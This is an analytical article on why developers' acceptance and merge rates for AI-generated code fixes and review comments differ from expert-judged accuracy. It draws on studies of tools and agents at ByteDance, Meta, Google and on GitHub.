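Tracking clicks on a "copy" button should count some of the developers who prefer their own editor, but it does not record what they did after pasting. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta saw the same preference among users of MetaMateCR, which turns reviewers' comments into patches, and added a search for matching code.

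Clicks are also easy to inflate. LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), an article about acceptance rates for coding assistants, quotes GitLab's chief technology officer, Sabrina Farmer, calling the rate "a measure of engagement". Some companies set targets for using AI tools, and Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog warns that developers may accept suggestions just to look productive. Such a developer can click "adopt" and undo the change a minute later. Arbel also points out that the rate can miss useful suggestions, because a suggestion can help a developer think through a problem even if none of its code gets used.

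### How diff matching works

ByteDance's replacement for clicks compares the model's patch with the developer's actual diff, the list of lines removed and added, which ByteDance extracts after the developer updates or merges the pull request. The fix counts as adopted only if the whole patch appears in that diff, so any deviation or partial overlap counts as non-adoption. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues mention measuring textual and semantic similarity, which suggests a less strict comparison, but their detailed description gives this all-or-nothing rule.

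Suppose that a linter warns that a Go function ignores a possible error when it reads a file. The model proposes this patch, where a minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign marks a line to add:

```diff
- data, _ := os.ReadFile(path)
+ data, err := os.ReadFile(path)
+ if err != nil {
+     return nil, err
+ }
```

A developer reads the patch, agrees with it and types it into an editor, but calls the variable `readErr` to keep it apart from another error in the same function:

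```diff
- data, _ := os.ReadFile(path)
+ data, readErr := os.ReadFile(path)
+ if readErr != nil {
+     return nil, readErr
+ }
```

The two versions do the same thing, and the developer took the repair from the suggestion. But only two of the five changed lines are identical (the removed line and the closing brace), so diff matching counts the fix as rejected.

The opposite error needs an even simpler case. Here the linter objects to comparing a true-or-false value with `true`:

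```diff
- if done == true {
+ if done {
```

There is only one obvious way to tidy this line, so a developer who sees the warning in an editor and never opens the pull request page will probably write the same edit, and diff matching will count it as the AI system's.

These examples suggest that diff matching overcounts adoptions of short, mechanical fixes and undercounts adoptions of longer ones that leave room for stylistic choices. The adoption count can therefore rise when a larger share of cases involves simple lint rules, even if the fixes are no better and developers treat them the same way.

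The undercount could be large. *Patterns of Developer Adoption of LLM-Generated Code Refactoring Suggestions* (2026) reports that developers often used a suggestion unchanged, but when they altered one heavily, they mostly deleted parts of it. ByteDance's rule counts a ten-line patch as rejected even if the developer keeps nine of the lines.

A looser rule can recover some of these cases. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied code suggestions that AI tools and human reviewers made in 300 GitHub projects. They treated each piece of code as a set of terms and measured how similar two pieces, A and B, were:

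Similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / max(|A|, |B|)

A suggestion counts as adopted if the developer edited the exact line it concerned, kept the change and merged the pull request, and if the submitted code is more similar to the suggestion than to the original code. Similarity is the number of terms that two pieces of code share, divided by the number of terms in the larger set.

In the file-reading example, the suggested code contains eight different terms, excluding punctuation: `data`, `err`, `os`, `ReadFile`, `path`, `if`, `nil` and `return`. The submitted code also contains eight and shares all but `err`, so their similarity is 7/8, or 0.875. The original line has five terms and shares four with the submitted code, so their similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. Since 0.875 is greater than 0.5, the fix with the renamed variable now counts as adopted. This method also produces more false positives, because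 a developer who wrote the `readErr` version without seeing the patch would count as an adopter too.

By this rule, developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from AI tools and 56.5% of the 25,673 from human reviewers. Zhong and colleagues also looked at 383 AI suggestions that received a reply but did not count as adopted. Only 28.7% were incorrect. For another 24.0%, someone had applied a different fix, and for 11.2%, someone said the problem was fixed but the researchers found no matching commit. Some of that last group may be adopted suggestions that the matching missed, and others may be fixes that nobody made.

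A company could estimate how many of its matches are coincidences by generating patches for a random sample of warnings without showing them to anyone. If 30% of the patches it shows later match the submitted code, and 12% of the hidden ones do, then showing the patches accounts for about 18 of the 30 percentage points. Li and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

It would be especially useful at ByteDance, because the company also retrains the model on the code developers submit. A model that learns to write what developers would have written anyway will match their code more often, whether or not they look at its suggestions.

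### Changed lines near a comment

If a tool posts a comment without a patch, there is nothing to match, but a simple alternative is to check whether the code near the comment changed afterwards. ByteDance uses an "Outdated Rate" based on later code changes to help decide which rules to retire from BitsAI-CR, its review-comment system.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of how much a measure can overcount when it treats any later change to a file as a success. The researchers followed 882 comments that two AI tools had attached to specific blocks of code in pull requests that later merged. Developers changed the file after 424 of the comments, or 48%. The researchers checked 50 of those cases by hand and found that the changes had addressed only 18 of the comments, or 36%. They then used a model-based classifier on the full set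 and estimated that developers had addressed 19.2% of one tool's comments and 6.5% of the other's, or about 17% overall. The 48% rate from counting every changed file is nearly three times that estimate.

A changed line is better evidence than a changed file, but the experiment also shows that the error depends on who wrote the comment. Of 50 comments by human reviewers on files that later changed, 40 had been at least partly addressed. A company that tested the changed-file rule on human comments would find it fairly accurate and could then badly misjudge its AI tool.

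Google used a small manual check to correct for this problem. For 6,000 AutoCommenter comments, the team tested whether the model would still make the same comment on the merged version of the code. For half of them, it would not. The team inspected 40 of those by hand and found that the code's author had directly resolved the issue in 80%, so they estimated that developers resolve about 40% of all comments. With only 40 inspections, the 95% interval around the 80% runs from about 65% to 90%, which puts the share of comments resolved between about 33% and 45%. The corrected estimate is still much better than the uncorrected 50%.

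Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested an outdated-line rule under controlled conditions. The rule marks a problem as resolved once the commented lines no longer appear word for word, and it never reopens it. In one example, a function should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. A developer reformats the line, so the rule marks the problem as resolved even though the function still accepts −3.

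Alenezi applied the rule to 441 review comments on small Python programs, each of which went through a scripted series of edits. After every edit, hidden tests checked whether the problem was still there. It was in 631 of these checks, and the rule wrongly marked it as resolved in 460 of them (72.9%). The rule also missed 41 of 561 real fixes because the scripted edits added new lines without changing the commented one.

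The 72.9% error rate comes from synthetic histories, so it does not estimate how often the rule fails in real projects. Alenezi chose how many edits of each kind to include, and 194 of the 460 errors came from purely cosmetic edits like the reformatting above. Without those edits, the error rate would be 61%. The experiment still shows that the rule cannot distinguish a cosmetic edit from a repair or detect when a later edit undoes a repair.

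### Merges and Meta's test-repair agent

Merging is a stricter standard because someone has to approve the change. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI agent at Meta that repairs code after a test fails. The agent reads the relevant files, edits the code and reruns the tests until they pass. Each patch must then pass an AI judge that screens for poor-quality work, as well as Meta's broader automatic checks. The agent publishes the patches that pass, and engineers on the responsible team review them.

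From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 changes. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and landed 405 ("land" is Meta's word for merge). The landed changes were 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed. The other 304 changes never received a review, so their failure to land is not evidence that they were wrong.

Engineers' comments suggest further reasons why a good patch might not land. The researchers sorted 100 comments by theme. The largest group, with 47 comments, was mostly about tests that somebody had already fixed, but it also included some about tests that failed only intermittently. Another six came from reviewers who did not know the code well enough and were looking for somebody who did. The comments were not a random sample, so these figures do not show how many patches each problem affected.

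A count of landed changes can also overstate what the agent achieved, because it gives an imperfect patch the same weight as a complete repair. Nineteen of the comments concerned partly correct patches. Engineers sometimes used these patches as starting points for their own repairs, and sometimes landed an imperfect patch because it was better than the existing code.

Meta responded to the comments in ways that could raise the land rate without improving the patches. The agent stopped publishing a patch if engineers had already attached their own change to the task, and Meta set up incentives for reviewing AI-generated code. Both were sensible, but comparing land rates before and after would not separate their effects from any improvement in the model.

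Some companies also track whether the merged code survives, which adds later developers' decisions to the reviewer's.

### What the denominator does

An acceptance rate depends on what the company divides by. Suppose a system generates 1,000 fixes in a month. A lint scan removes 400, and the system shows developers the other 600. They open 200 and accept 150. The acceptance rate is 15% of the fixes generated, 25% of those shown, or 75% of those opened.

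| Stage | Fixes | Accepted fixes as a share of this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,000 | 15% |
| Shown | 600 | 25% |
| Opened | 200 | 75% |
| Accepted | 150 | |

A company could call any of these percentages its acceptance rate. The 15% is the share of the system's output that ends up in the code. The 75% is how often a fix satisfies a developer who was interested enough to open it, and the 400 unopened fixes might not have done as well. If the company uses diff matching, dividing by fixes opened does not make sense, because the accepted fixes can include some that nobody opened.

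Google's system for turning reviewers' comments into suggested edits shows how much an acceptance rate can depend on its denominator. Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML* reports that code authors applied 40% to 50% of the edits they previewed. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) reports that code authors addressed 7.5% of all reviewer comments by applying an edit. If both figures cover roughly the same period, they imply that code authors previewed an edit for only about 15% to 19% of comments.

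Filtering out weak fixes also raises the acceptance rate, sometimes at the expense of good ones. Before Meta deployed its test-repair agent, engineers labelled 244 of its patches and judged 57 acceptable, or 23%. The AI judge rejected 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches but also 11 of the acceptable ones, which left 46 acceptable patches out of 161, or 29%. This filtering may well be worthwhile, since bad patches waste reviewers' time, but the higher percentage does not mean that the agent got better at repairing code. Meta's published land rate has the same limitation, because it leaves out every patch that the judge or the automatic checks had already rejected.

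Even the number of suggestions shown can be uncertain. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) studied Kleene, an AI reviewer that developers at the Japanese company GA technologies run on their own code before opening a pull request. Kleene does not log when it displays a comment, so the researchers counted every comment as presented unless the records marked it as withheld. They counted 7,697 of the 13,287 comments Kleene drafted in 65 days as presented. Some of these were still awaiting a decision when the developer ended the session, and the logs do not show whether anybody saw them. An unseen comment lowers the acceptance rate as much as one a developer read and declined, although only the refusal is evidence about quality.

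Kleene's count of successes also has problems. The log marks a repair "fixed" whether a developer chose to make it or Kleene made it in automatic mode. Of the 190 fixed comments that Asada and colleagues looked at, all citing one of the company's own review rules, 139 came from sessions in which developers made the decisions. Fifty-eight of the 190 also pointed to the same file and line as another fixed comment in the same session, so one repair may have counted twice.

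Li and colleagues published adoption counts for BitsAI-Fix but no acceptance rate. Besides the totals of over 5,000 developers and 12,000 issues, they report over 2,000 adoptions a week by about 1,000 weekly active adopters (developers who adopted at least one fix that week).

These counts are good evidence that people use the system, though most use seems light, at about two fixes a week for each active adopter and between two and three issues in total for each developer. But Li and colleagues do not report how many fixes the system generated or showed over the same period. Developers would have adopted 80% of the fixes if it showed 15,000, but only 10% if it showed 120,000. The counts would also have grown as ByteDance extended the system to more repositories, even if developers had become less likely to accept each fix.

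## Why accepted fixes and correct fixes differ

When a company offers its acceptance rate as evidence of quality, it relies on an argument that it seldom spells out. A developer who accepts a fix is a competent person who has looked at the code and is willing to answer for it, so acceptance should be nearly as good as an expert label and a great deal cheaper. The argument has four premises:

- The developer saw the fix.
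- The developer examined it.
- The developer could judge whether it was correct.
- The developer decided on its merits.

The acceptance rate would equal accuracy if all four premises held for every fix and developers judged fixes only on correctness. But each premise fails fairly often, and there is no reason to expect the failures to cancel out. The acceptance rate falls when developers never see some of the correct fixes, and rises when they approve wrong ones without reading them.

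### The arithmetic of acceptance

A simple identity connects the two measures:

a = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Here, a is the acceptance rate, p is accuracy, s is the accept-if-correct rate, and f is the accept-if-wrong rate. The term p·s is the share of all fixes that are correct and accepted, and (1 − p)·f is the share that are wrong and accepted. Every accepted fix is either correct or wrong, so the equation holds however developers behave, as long as all four numbers describe the same fixes and use the same standard of correctness.

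Suppose that a system shows developers 1,000 fixes and 800 of them are correct. If developers accept 70% of the correct fixes and 20% of the wrong ones, they accept 560 + 40 = 600, so the acceptance rate is 60%. Very different systems can produce the same rate:

| Accuracy (p) | Accept-if-correct (s) | Accept-if-wrong (f) | Correct fixes accepted | Wrong fixes accepted | Acceptance rate (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
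| 90% | 65% | 15% | 585 | 15 | 60% |
| 80% | 70% | 20% | 560 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 450 | 150 | 60% |
| 30% | 95% | 45% | 285 | 315 | 60% |

A team that knows only its 60% acceptance rate cannot tell which row describes it, and in the last row more than half of the accepted fixes are wrong. The equation has three unknowns, so the team cannot calculate p from a alone. In the extreme case, developers accept correct and wrong fixes equally often, so s equals f and the acceptance rate does not depend on accuracy.

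Stronger assumptions would narrow the range of possible accuracy. Accuracy would be at least as high as the acceptance rate if developers never accepted a wrong fix, and at most as high if they accepted every correct one. A company that has estimated how often its developers accept correct fixes and how often they accept wrong ones can calculate accuracy from the overall acceptance rate, although those two rates can change over time.

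### Whether developers see and examine fixes

Developers never look at some fixes, including about a fifth of the changes from Meta's test-repair agent. If they look at only half of the fixes, then s, f and the acceptance rate all halve, although the fixes are just as good.

Automatic closures have a similar effect. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied performance fixes (changes meant to make software faster or less wasteful) that coding agents had submitted to GitHub projects. One of these agents, Devin, closes its own pull requests after a week without activity. It closed 37 of the fixes this way, and each closure counts as a rejection even though 26 of the threads contain no human comment.

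It is harder to find out whether a developer who saw a fix also examined it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines recorded reviews in AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. Of 33,596 pull requests in fairly popular projects, 61.38% had no recorded review, and more than half of the rest were reviewed only by AI tools. Humans took part in reviewing only about 16% of the total.

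That figure reflects the projects as much as the agents. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, humans helped review about 30% of the agents' pull requests and about 31% of the humans'. The content of their comments differed more, with about 26% of those on agents' pull requests being instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on humans' pull requests. Most of the other comments were in a broad category that includes both detailed criticism and a simple "thanks".

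Someone may have read the code even if no review was recorded. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) says more generally that review records reveal little about how individual reviewers assess a change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This is some evidence that they examined the AI-generated code more closely, but that code may also have needed more correction.

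A recorded review also does not prove that a human read anything. Qi and colleagues found that in the open-source project crewAI, a maintainer's account had commented on 220 of 283 agent pull requests to say that "a crew of AI Agents" had done the review. On 162 of those 220, nobody had commented except that account and the pull request's author.

The clearest signs of light review come from developers who merge the work of agents they ran themselves. Qi and colleagues counted 306 such merges. Developers made 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of these fast merges had no human comment. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, merged a 19-line fix from OpenAI's agent Codex four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to store a spectrogram's data so that zooming would not recompute it, but the new code never fills in the field it checks, so the program still recomputes the data.

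Acceptance also varies with who reviews the changes. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that 68.37% of agents' pull requests were merged when only humans had reviewed them, compared with 45.20% when only AI tools had. People may choose to review the more promising changes, so the gap does not show that human review makes a merge more likely. Still, a company could change its acceptance rate by changing its review policy, even if the fixes stayed the same.

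### Whether developers can judge a fix

A developer can read a fix carefully and still misjudge whether it is correct. In Le and colleagues' study, professional developers often disagreed about a patch even when they had the human fix for comparison. A developer deciding whether to accept a new fix usually has no human fix to compare it with.

Reviewers cannot judge some fixes just by reading them. To reliably check a claim that a change doubles a program's speed, for example, they need to run the program repeatedly under controlled conditions. Devin opened a pull request in the scheduling software Cal.com and claimed that it cut one calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, another approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it opened. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. Reviewers asked for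 a measurement in only 13 of the 480 rejected fixes that Qi and colleagues studied.

Errors of judgement do the most damage when most of the fixes are wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a set of 1,988 patches from PraPR, an automatic repair tool. All looked plausible, but labellers had marked only 83 as correct. Suppose developers judged these patches very well, accepting 90% of the correct ones and just 10% of the wrong ones. They would accept about 75 correct patches and 190 wrong ones, so 72% of the accepted patches would be wrong.

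The direct way to measure s and f is to give developers fixes whose correctness is known and see which they accept. *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2022) proposes such an experiment. Reviewers would classify each security patch as correct, partially correct or wrong, and choose which to adopt. The researchers predicted that reviewers would recognise wrong patches more easily than correct ones, but would mistake partially correct patches for correct ones.

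These were hypotheses made before the experiment, but the second matters for code fixes because many wrong fixes are partial, like GPT-4o's half-finished repair of a memory leak. If reviewers cannot tell partial fixes from complete ones, f will depend heavily on the kinds of mistakes the system makes, and a system's acceptance rate could rise because its errors became subtler, even if it was no more accurate.

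### What a merge depends on

*Merged, Not Measured* is the most detailed test of whether maintainers accept or reject fixes on their merits, because Qi and colleagues compared merged and rejected fixes and then ran some of each. They started with 71,677 pull requests by six agents, which they narrowed to 1,613 candidates using a text filter and three language models. Two researchers independently classified every candidate, with a third to settle disagreements, and confirmed 1,262 performance fixes in 582 projects.

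By October 2025, 1,105 of the fixes had closed, and 625 (57%) had merged. The median merge took 1.2 hours and the median rejection about a day. Of the rejections, 61% had no stated reason and 37% came within 24 hours without any human comment.

The agents' merge rates ranged from 73% for Codex to 30% for Devin, partly because of who can merge. Codex's pull requests appear under the account of the developer who ran it, and that developer usually merges them. Devin uses a bot account, so somebody else has to agree to the merge. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because Cursor's pull requests also appear under the developer's account and only 42% of them were merged.

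The project's history with the agent was a better guide to the outcome than anything the researchers recorded about what the fix did:

| Earlier pull requests by the same agent in the project | Share of performance fixes merged |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Some, but none merged | 31% |
| 1 to 4 merged | 51% |
| 5 to 19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Similarly, projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% merged 84%. Using a statistical model that accounted for the agent, the size and content of the change, and other factors, Qi and colleagues estimated that the odds of a merge were 13.7 times as high (95% interval 6.3 to 30.0) in a project that had merged all of its earlier agent pull requests as in one that had merged none. But they detected no association between merging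 and the kind of inefficiency, and merge rates were similar for fixes that changed the tests (55%) and those that didn't (58%).

This association does not prove that maintainers ignore quality. A project may have merged many earlier changes because its developers give the agent well-chosen tasks, in which case its new fixes may be better too. The share of deletions was the one property of the patches that did matter consistently. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held within the same agent and the same project. Maintainers seem to prefer fixes that replace existing code to fixes that mostly add new code.

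The researchers also gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project, and asked which it would merge without showing it the outcomes. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, mostly for readability and simplicity. Some merged patches may have improved during review, and the model may have seen these public pull requests in training. Still, the result is hard to explain if maintainers decide on history alone.

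#### What happened when the fixes ran

Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 merged fixes and ran the old and new code 12 times each at three workload sizes. They counted a fix as successful if, on the largest workload, it brought a statistically clear gain of at least 5% and reached any figure claimed for it. Eighteen fixes were successful, 3 improved performance by less than claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

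They also generated tests for the changed lines. In 14 of the 30, the merged fix changed the program's behaviour in a way that its description did not mention, on inputs that its own tests did not cover. For example, a fix to a Java library replaced a simple search with a faster binary search that could miss a key if a program had inserted the keys in descending order. The project later corrected this. The tests that came with the fixes were little help, because in 17 of the 28 cases where they could run on the old code, they also passed on it.

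The researchers then sampled 30 rejected fixes that had been submitted with a measurement and could run 23 of them. Six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement (or a 1.2-fold gain if no figure was given), 4 achieved less, and 13 showed no improvement. One of the 13 was supposed to make a function two to seven times as fast, but the function took about two and a half times as long on 1,000 inputs. But one of the six cut the re-rendering of a chart 37-fold, so its project turned down a real gain.

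In the reruns, 18 of 30 merged fixes and 6 of 23 rejected fixes passed, but this difference is not evidence that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones, because the two groups were chosen and tested differently. Qi and colleagues chose the merged fixes partly because they were easy to run and included a test change, and the rejected ones because they reported a measurement. The rejected fixes had only three runs per version and a different pass mark, and an AI agent had to invent the workload for 16 of them. The reruns therefore provide no estimate of s or f. They do rule out the ideal case, because maintainers merged some fixes that did not work and rejected some that did.

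#### The same fix from different authors

In one case, an agent and later a human proposed the same fix, but only the human's was merged. The agent, Devin, opened a pull request to delete two lines in crewAI that, according to its description, duplicated text in the prompts sent to a language model. Nobody approved it, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

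Comparing agents with humans on merge rates is misleading for a related reason. In five projects that Qi and colleagues examined closely, 80% of humans' pull requests were merged, compared with 41% of agents'. But many of the humans had permission to merge their own changes and did so without approval. The rates for merges by someone other than the author were 35% for humans and 39% for agents.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that held correctness roughly constant. The researchers analysed the choices of 93 people, 79 master's students and 14 professionals, who each saw four real security holes in Java programs and had to pick one of two patches for each hole. Every patch had passed tests that exposed the hole, and the researchers had checked by hand that it could close the hole without changing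 the program's original behaviour. An expert would therefore probably have labelled both patches correct.

Participants mentioned security in 45% of their explanations, ease of understanding in 36% and maintainability in 20%. Their ratings of the patches were consistent with this. When participants rated their understanding of one patch a point higher than the other, the odds of choosing that patch were about 2.5 times as high. Believing that a patch preserved the program's existing behaviour had a similar effect, at 2.6 times.

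After each choice, Iannone and colleagues told participants that a human had written one patch and an AI system the other, when in fact GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all of them. They report a tendency to switch to the supposedly human patch, and some participants admitted the bias, but most ignored the information. The study had only 14 professionals, too few to draw a separate conclusion about which judgements drove their choices, so it is uncertain how strong these preferences are in a company.

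### Why agents' bug fixes go unmerged

A company that treats rejections as errors needs to know why developers reject fixes. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers 8,106 bug fixes by five coding agents. Projects had merged 65.0%, closed 26.1% without merging and left 8.9% open. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 326 closed fixes and independently chose the main reason each was rejected. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.82.

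| Main reason for closing without a merge | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another pull request solved the problem | 72 | 22.1% |
| Tests failed | 59 | 18.1% |
| The fix was incorrect or incomplete | 50 | 15.3% |
| Inactivity | 30 | 9.2% |
| The problem was low priority or obsolete | 26 | 8.0% |
| Reviewers started but did not finish | 18 | 5.5% |
| Maintainers rejected the fix after revisions | 16 | 4.9% |
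| Nobody reviewed it | 15 | 4.6% |
| No explanation | 13 | 4.0% |
| Deployment failed | 10 | 3.1% |
| The build failed | 7 | 2.1% |
| Other | 10 | 3.1% |

Technical failures (tests, builds, deployment, and incorrect or incomplete fixes) account for 126 of the 326, or 39%. Another 161, or 49%, closed because the problem had gone away or mattered little, or because no review reached a conclusion. Those closures are not evidence that the code was wrong. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a separate study by Peralta and colleagues with a similar result, which attributed 35.7% of rejected pull requests to clear agent failures.

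Projects merged about 71% of the bug fixes that had closed. If the sample is representative, 49% of the rejections had little to do with the code, and excluding them would raise the merge rate to about 83%. This higher rate is still not an estimate of accuracy, because it assumes that every merged fix was correct.

The reasons for closure also differed between agents. Codex accounted for 50 of the 59 closures for failing tests, and Devin accounted for 27 of the 30 closures for inactivity. A lower merge rate may therefore reflect worse code from one agent and less attention from reviewers for another.

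### What happens after the merge

Later problems in merged code are evidence about f because they can reveal wrong fixes that reviewers accepted. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran the static analyser SonarQube on Python projects before and after each of 1,210 merged bug fixes by coding agents. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new issue.

Most of the 1,190 new issues were "code smells", such as duplicated text or overly complex functions, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong. SonarQube classified only 48 as bugs, though it rated 41 of those at its highest severity. The most common bug was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments, which typically crashes a Python program when it reaches that line.

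These results are weak evidence about correctness because static analysers can raise false alarms and miss most logic errors. Cynthia and colleagues also had no human fixes for comparison and did not scan rejected fixes, so they could not test whether reviewers had filtered out the worst code. Their data do show that merged code is not always clean.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for a more direct sign of trouble by checking whether someone later repaired the change. They followed merged pull requests of all kinds, not just bug fixes, in popular GitHub projects. For each one, they searched for a later fix in the same project that merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. Busy files change often, so some of these matches could be unrelated to the original change. Two researchers therefore labelled a sample of the matches by hand, and a language model then judged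 the rest. In a check, human labels confirmed 90% of the pairs that the model had classed as direct fixes.

Of 4,505 merged agent changes, 22.9% had a possible follow-up fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one. In a period that covered both agent and human changes, verified fixes followed 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes and 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

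Merged agent changes were repaired more often, but only by a little over one percentage point. Both percentages are probably too low, since the method misses repairs that took longer than 30 days or touched other files, as well as defects that nobody noticed. The gap could also partly reflect how easy agents make repairs. The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agent changes, and a developer with an agent at hand may correct small faults that others would leave.

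A company cannot treat a long review as proof that an accepted fix is sound. Across all projects, agent changes that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and had attracted fewer review comments. But among changes in the same project, one with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, probably because difficult changes attract more discussion and also contain more mistakes.

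### When a correct fix is not wanted

The case for acceptance rates is stronger when they are not treated as a substitute for accuracy, because developers do not want every correct change. A lint fix may be correct and still waste a reviewer's time if the team plans to delete the file next week. A label that covers only correctness would count that fix as a success, but developers would probably reject it, which would lower the acceptance rate.

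Qi and colleagues describe two fixes of this kind. In a project called Thoth, GitHub's Copilot delayed some slow imports until a program's first command, and the reported time to load a module fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer closed the pull request, pointing out that every session runs that command, so users would still wait for the imports. In GitButler, a tool for managing code changes, Copilot added a service to cache users' names and email addresses. The maintainer declined it because the project's query system already had caching built in. Both maintainers had sound reasons to refuse the patches, even if the code ran exactly as described, and someone who did not know the projects could easily have missed those reasons.

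The classic evidence that programmers value something other than correctness comes from a study done when models were far weaker. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) asked 49 experienced programmers to rate AI-written solutions to short Python problems. For each problem, participants saw the AI's solution next to a correct one and rated whether the two did the same thing, how useful the AI's version would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to correct.

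Participants rated 90 of the 213 solutions that failed their tests (42%) as at least somewhat useful, along with all but 2 of the 77 that passed. Usefulness ratings correlated more strongly with how little effort a correction would need (0.94) than with perceived accuracy (0.87).

The 42% is not an estimate for typical AI code, because the researchers deliberately included many problems on which test results and textual similarity disagreed. Being a useful starting point is also a much lower standard than being ready to merge. A nearly correct suggestion can save time when a tool completes code as somebody types, but a lint fix that goes straight into the next commit has to be correct unless the developer notices and repairs the error first. Meta's engineers sometimes used partly correct patches as starting points, so the finding still applies to tools whose users expect to edit the result.

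Newer evidence suggests that developers also value simplicity and clarity. Participants in the 2026 security experiment chose patches they could understand, and the merged performance fixes tended to replace code instead of adding to it. These preferences are reasonable because the team has to maintain whatever it accepts. Acceptance therefore matters to a company deciding whether its system is worth running. But a rejection may mean that the fix was wrong, unnecessary, hard to read or overlooked, and the acceptance rate counts all four the same way.

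## Systems that reported both measures

Few companies have published both expert judgements and data on developer behaviour for the same AI system, and most that did were testing tools that write review comments rather than fixes. Comments are still a useful comparison, because experts can judge whether they are correct and developers can choose whether to act on them.

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tracked ByteDance's review-comment system for 18 weeks. Maddila and colleagues give a benchmark score and acceptance rates for Meta's MetaMateCR, which writes fixes. Google had developers and independent raters judge the same comments from AutoCommenter. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared expert labels with developers' actions for 11 review tools on GitHub.

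The BitsAI-Fix results cannot be used to compare expert labels with acceptance rates. Li and colleagues report labels from the pilot, but their adoption counts mostly cover the period after the full rollout and are given without the totals needed to calculate an acceptance rate.

Two measures agree in level if their percentages are close, in ranking if they put systems in the same order, and in trend if they rise and fall together. Ranking and trend can agree even when level does not. Rearranging the identity that links acceptance to accuracy shows why:

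a = f + p·(s − f)

If s is 70% and f is 20%, as in the earlier example, every 10 points of accuracy add 5 points to the acceptance rate. The more accurate system therefore always has the higher acceptance rate, although a system's accuracy and acceptance rate usually differ. This holds only if s and f are roughly the same for every system, or in every month.

In the table below, the expert figure comes first in each pair:

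| System | Level | Ranking | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitsAI-CR | Far apart (75.0% and 26.7%) | Not tested | Diverged for ten weeks, then both rose |
| MetaMateCR | Far apart (68.0% and 28.7%) | Same order for three models | Not tested separately |
| AutoCommenter | Close for ratings (60% and 54%), not for code changes | Not tested | Both rose after one change |
| CodeReviewBench tools | Fairly close (60.7% and 53.6%) | Similar order for 11 tools | Same direction for five updates |

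### Agreement in level

Google's two figures were the closest together, at 60% useful according to raters and 54% according to developers. They date from April 2023, when about 3,000 volunteers had access to AutoCommenter. According to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, Google told the raters to consider whether they would act on a comment as well as whether it was correct, so both groups were answering much the same question about the same comments.

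Ratings and code changes agreed much less well. After AutoCommenter had reached all of Google's developers, more than 80% of responses were positive, but Google estimated that developers resolved only about 40% of comments. OpenAI's code reviewer, part of its Codex coding agent, shows a similar gap. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, while developers inside OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of comments. Experienced engineers also graded the reviewer's comments, but on commits from open-source projects, so their grades and the 52.7% come from different code.

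Alenezi cites an even higher rate from the appliance maker Beko, where 73.8% of automated comments were resolved. Each company counts a different event, so these rates cannot be used to rank the tools.

At ByteDance, the two measures were nearly 50 points apart. The BitsAI-CR team labelled a daily sample, usually no more than 10% of the output, and compiled the results weekly. Labelled precision, the share of comments that were correct, peaked at 75.0%. The Outdated Rate, which peaked at 26.7%, is the share of comments developers saw during a one-week window for which any flagged line later changed.

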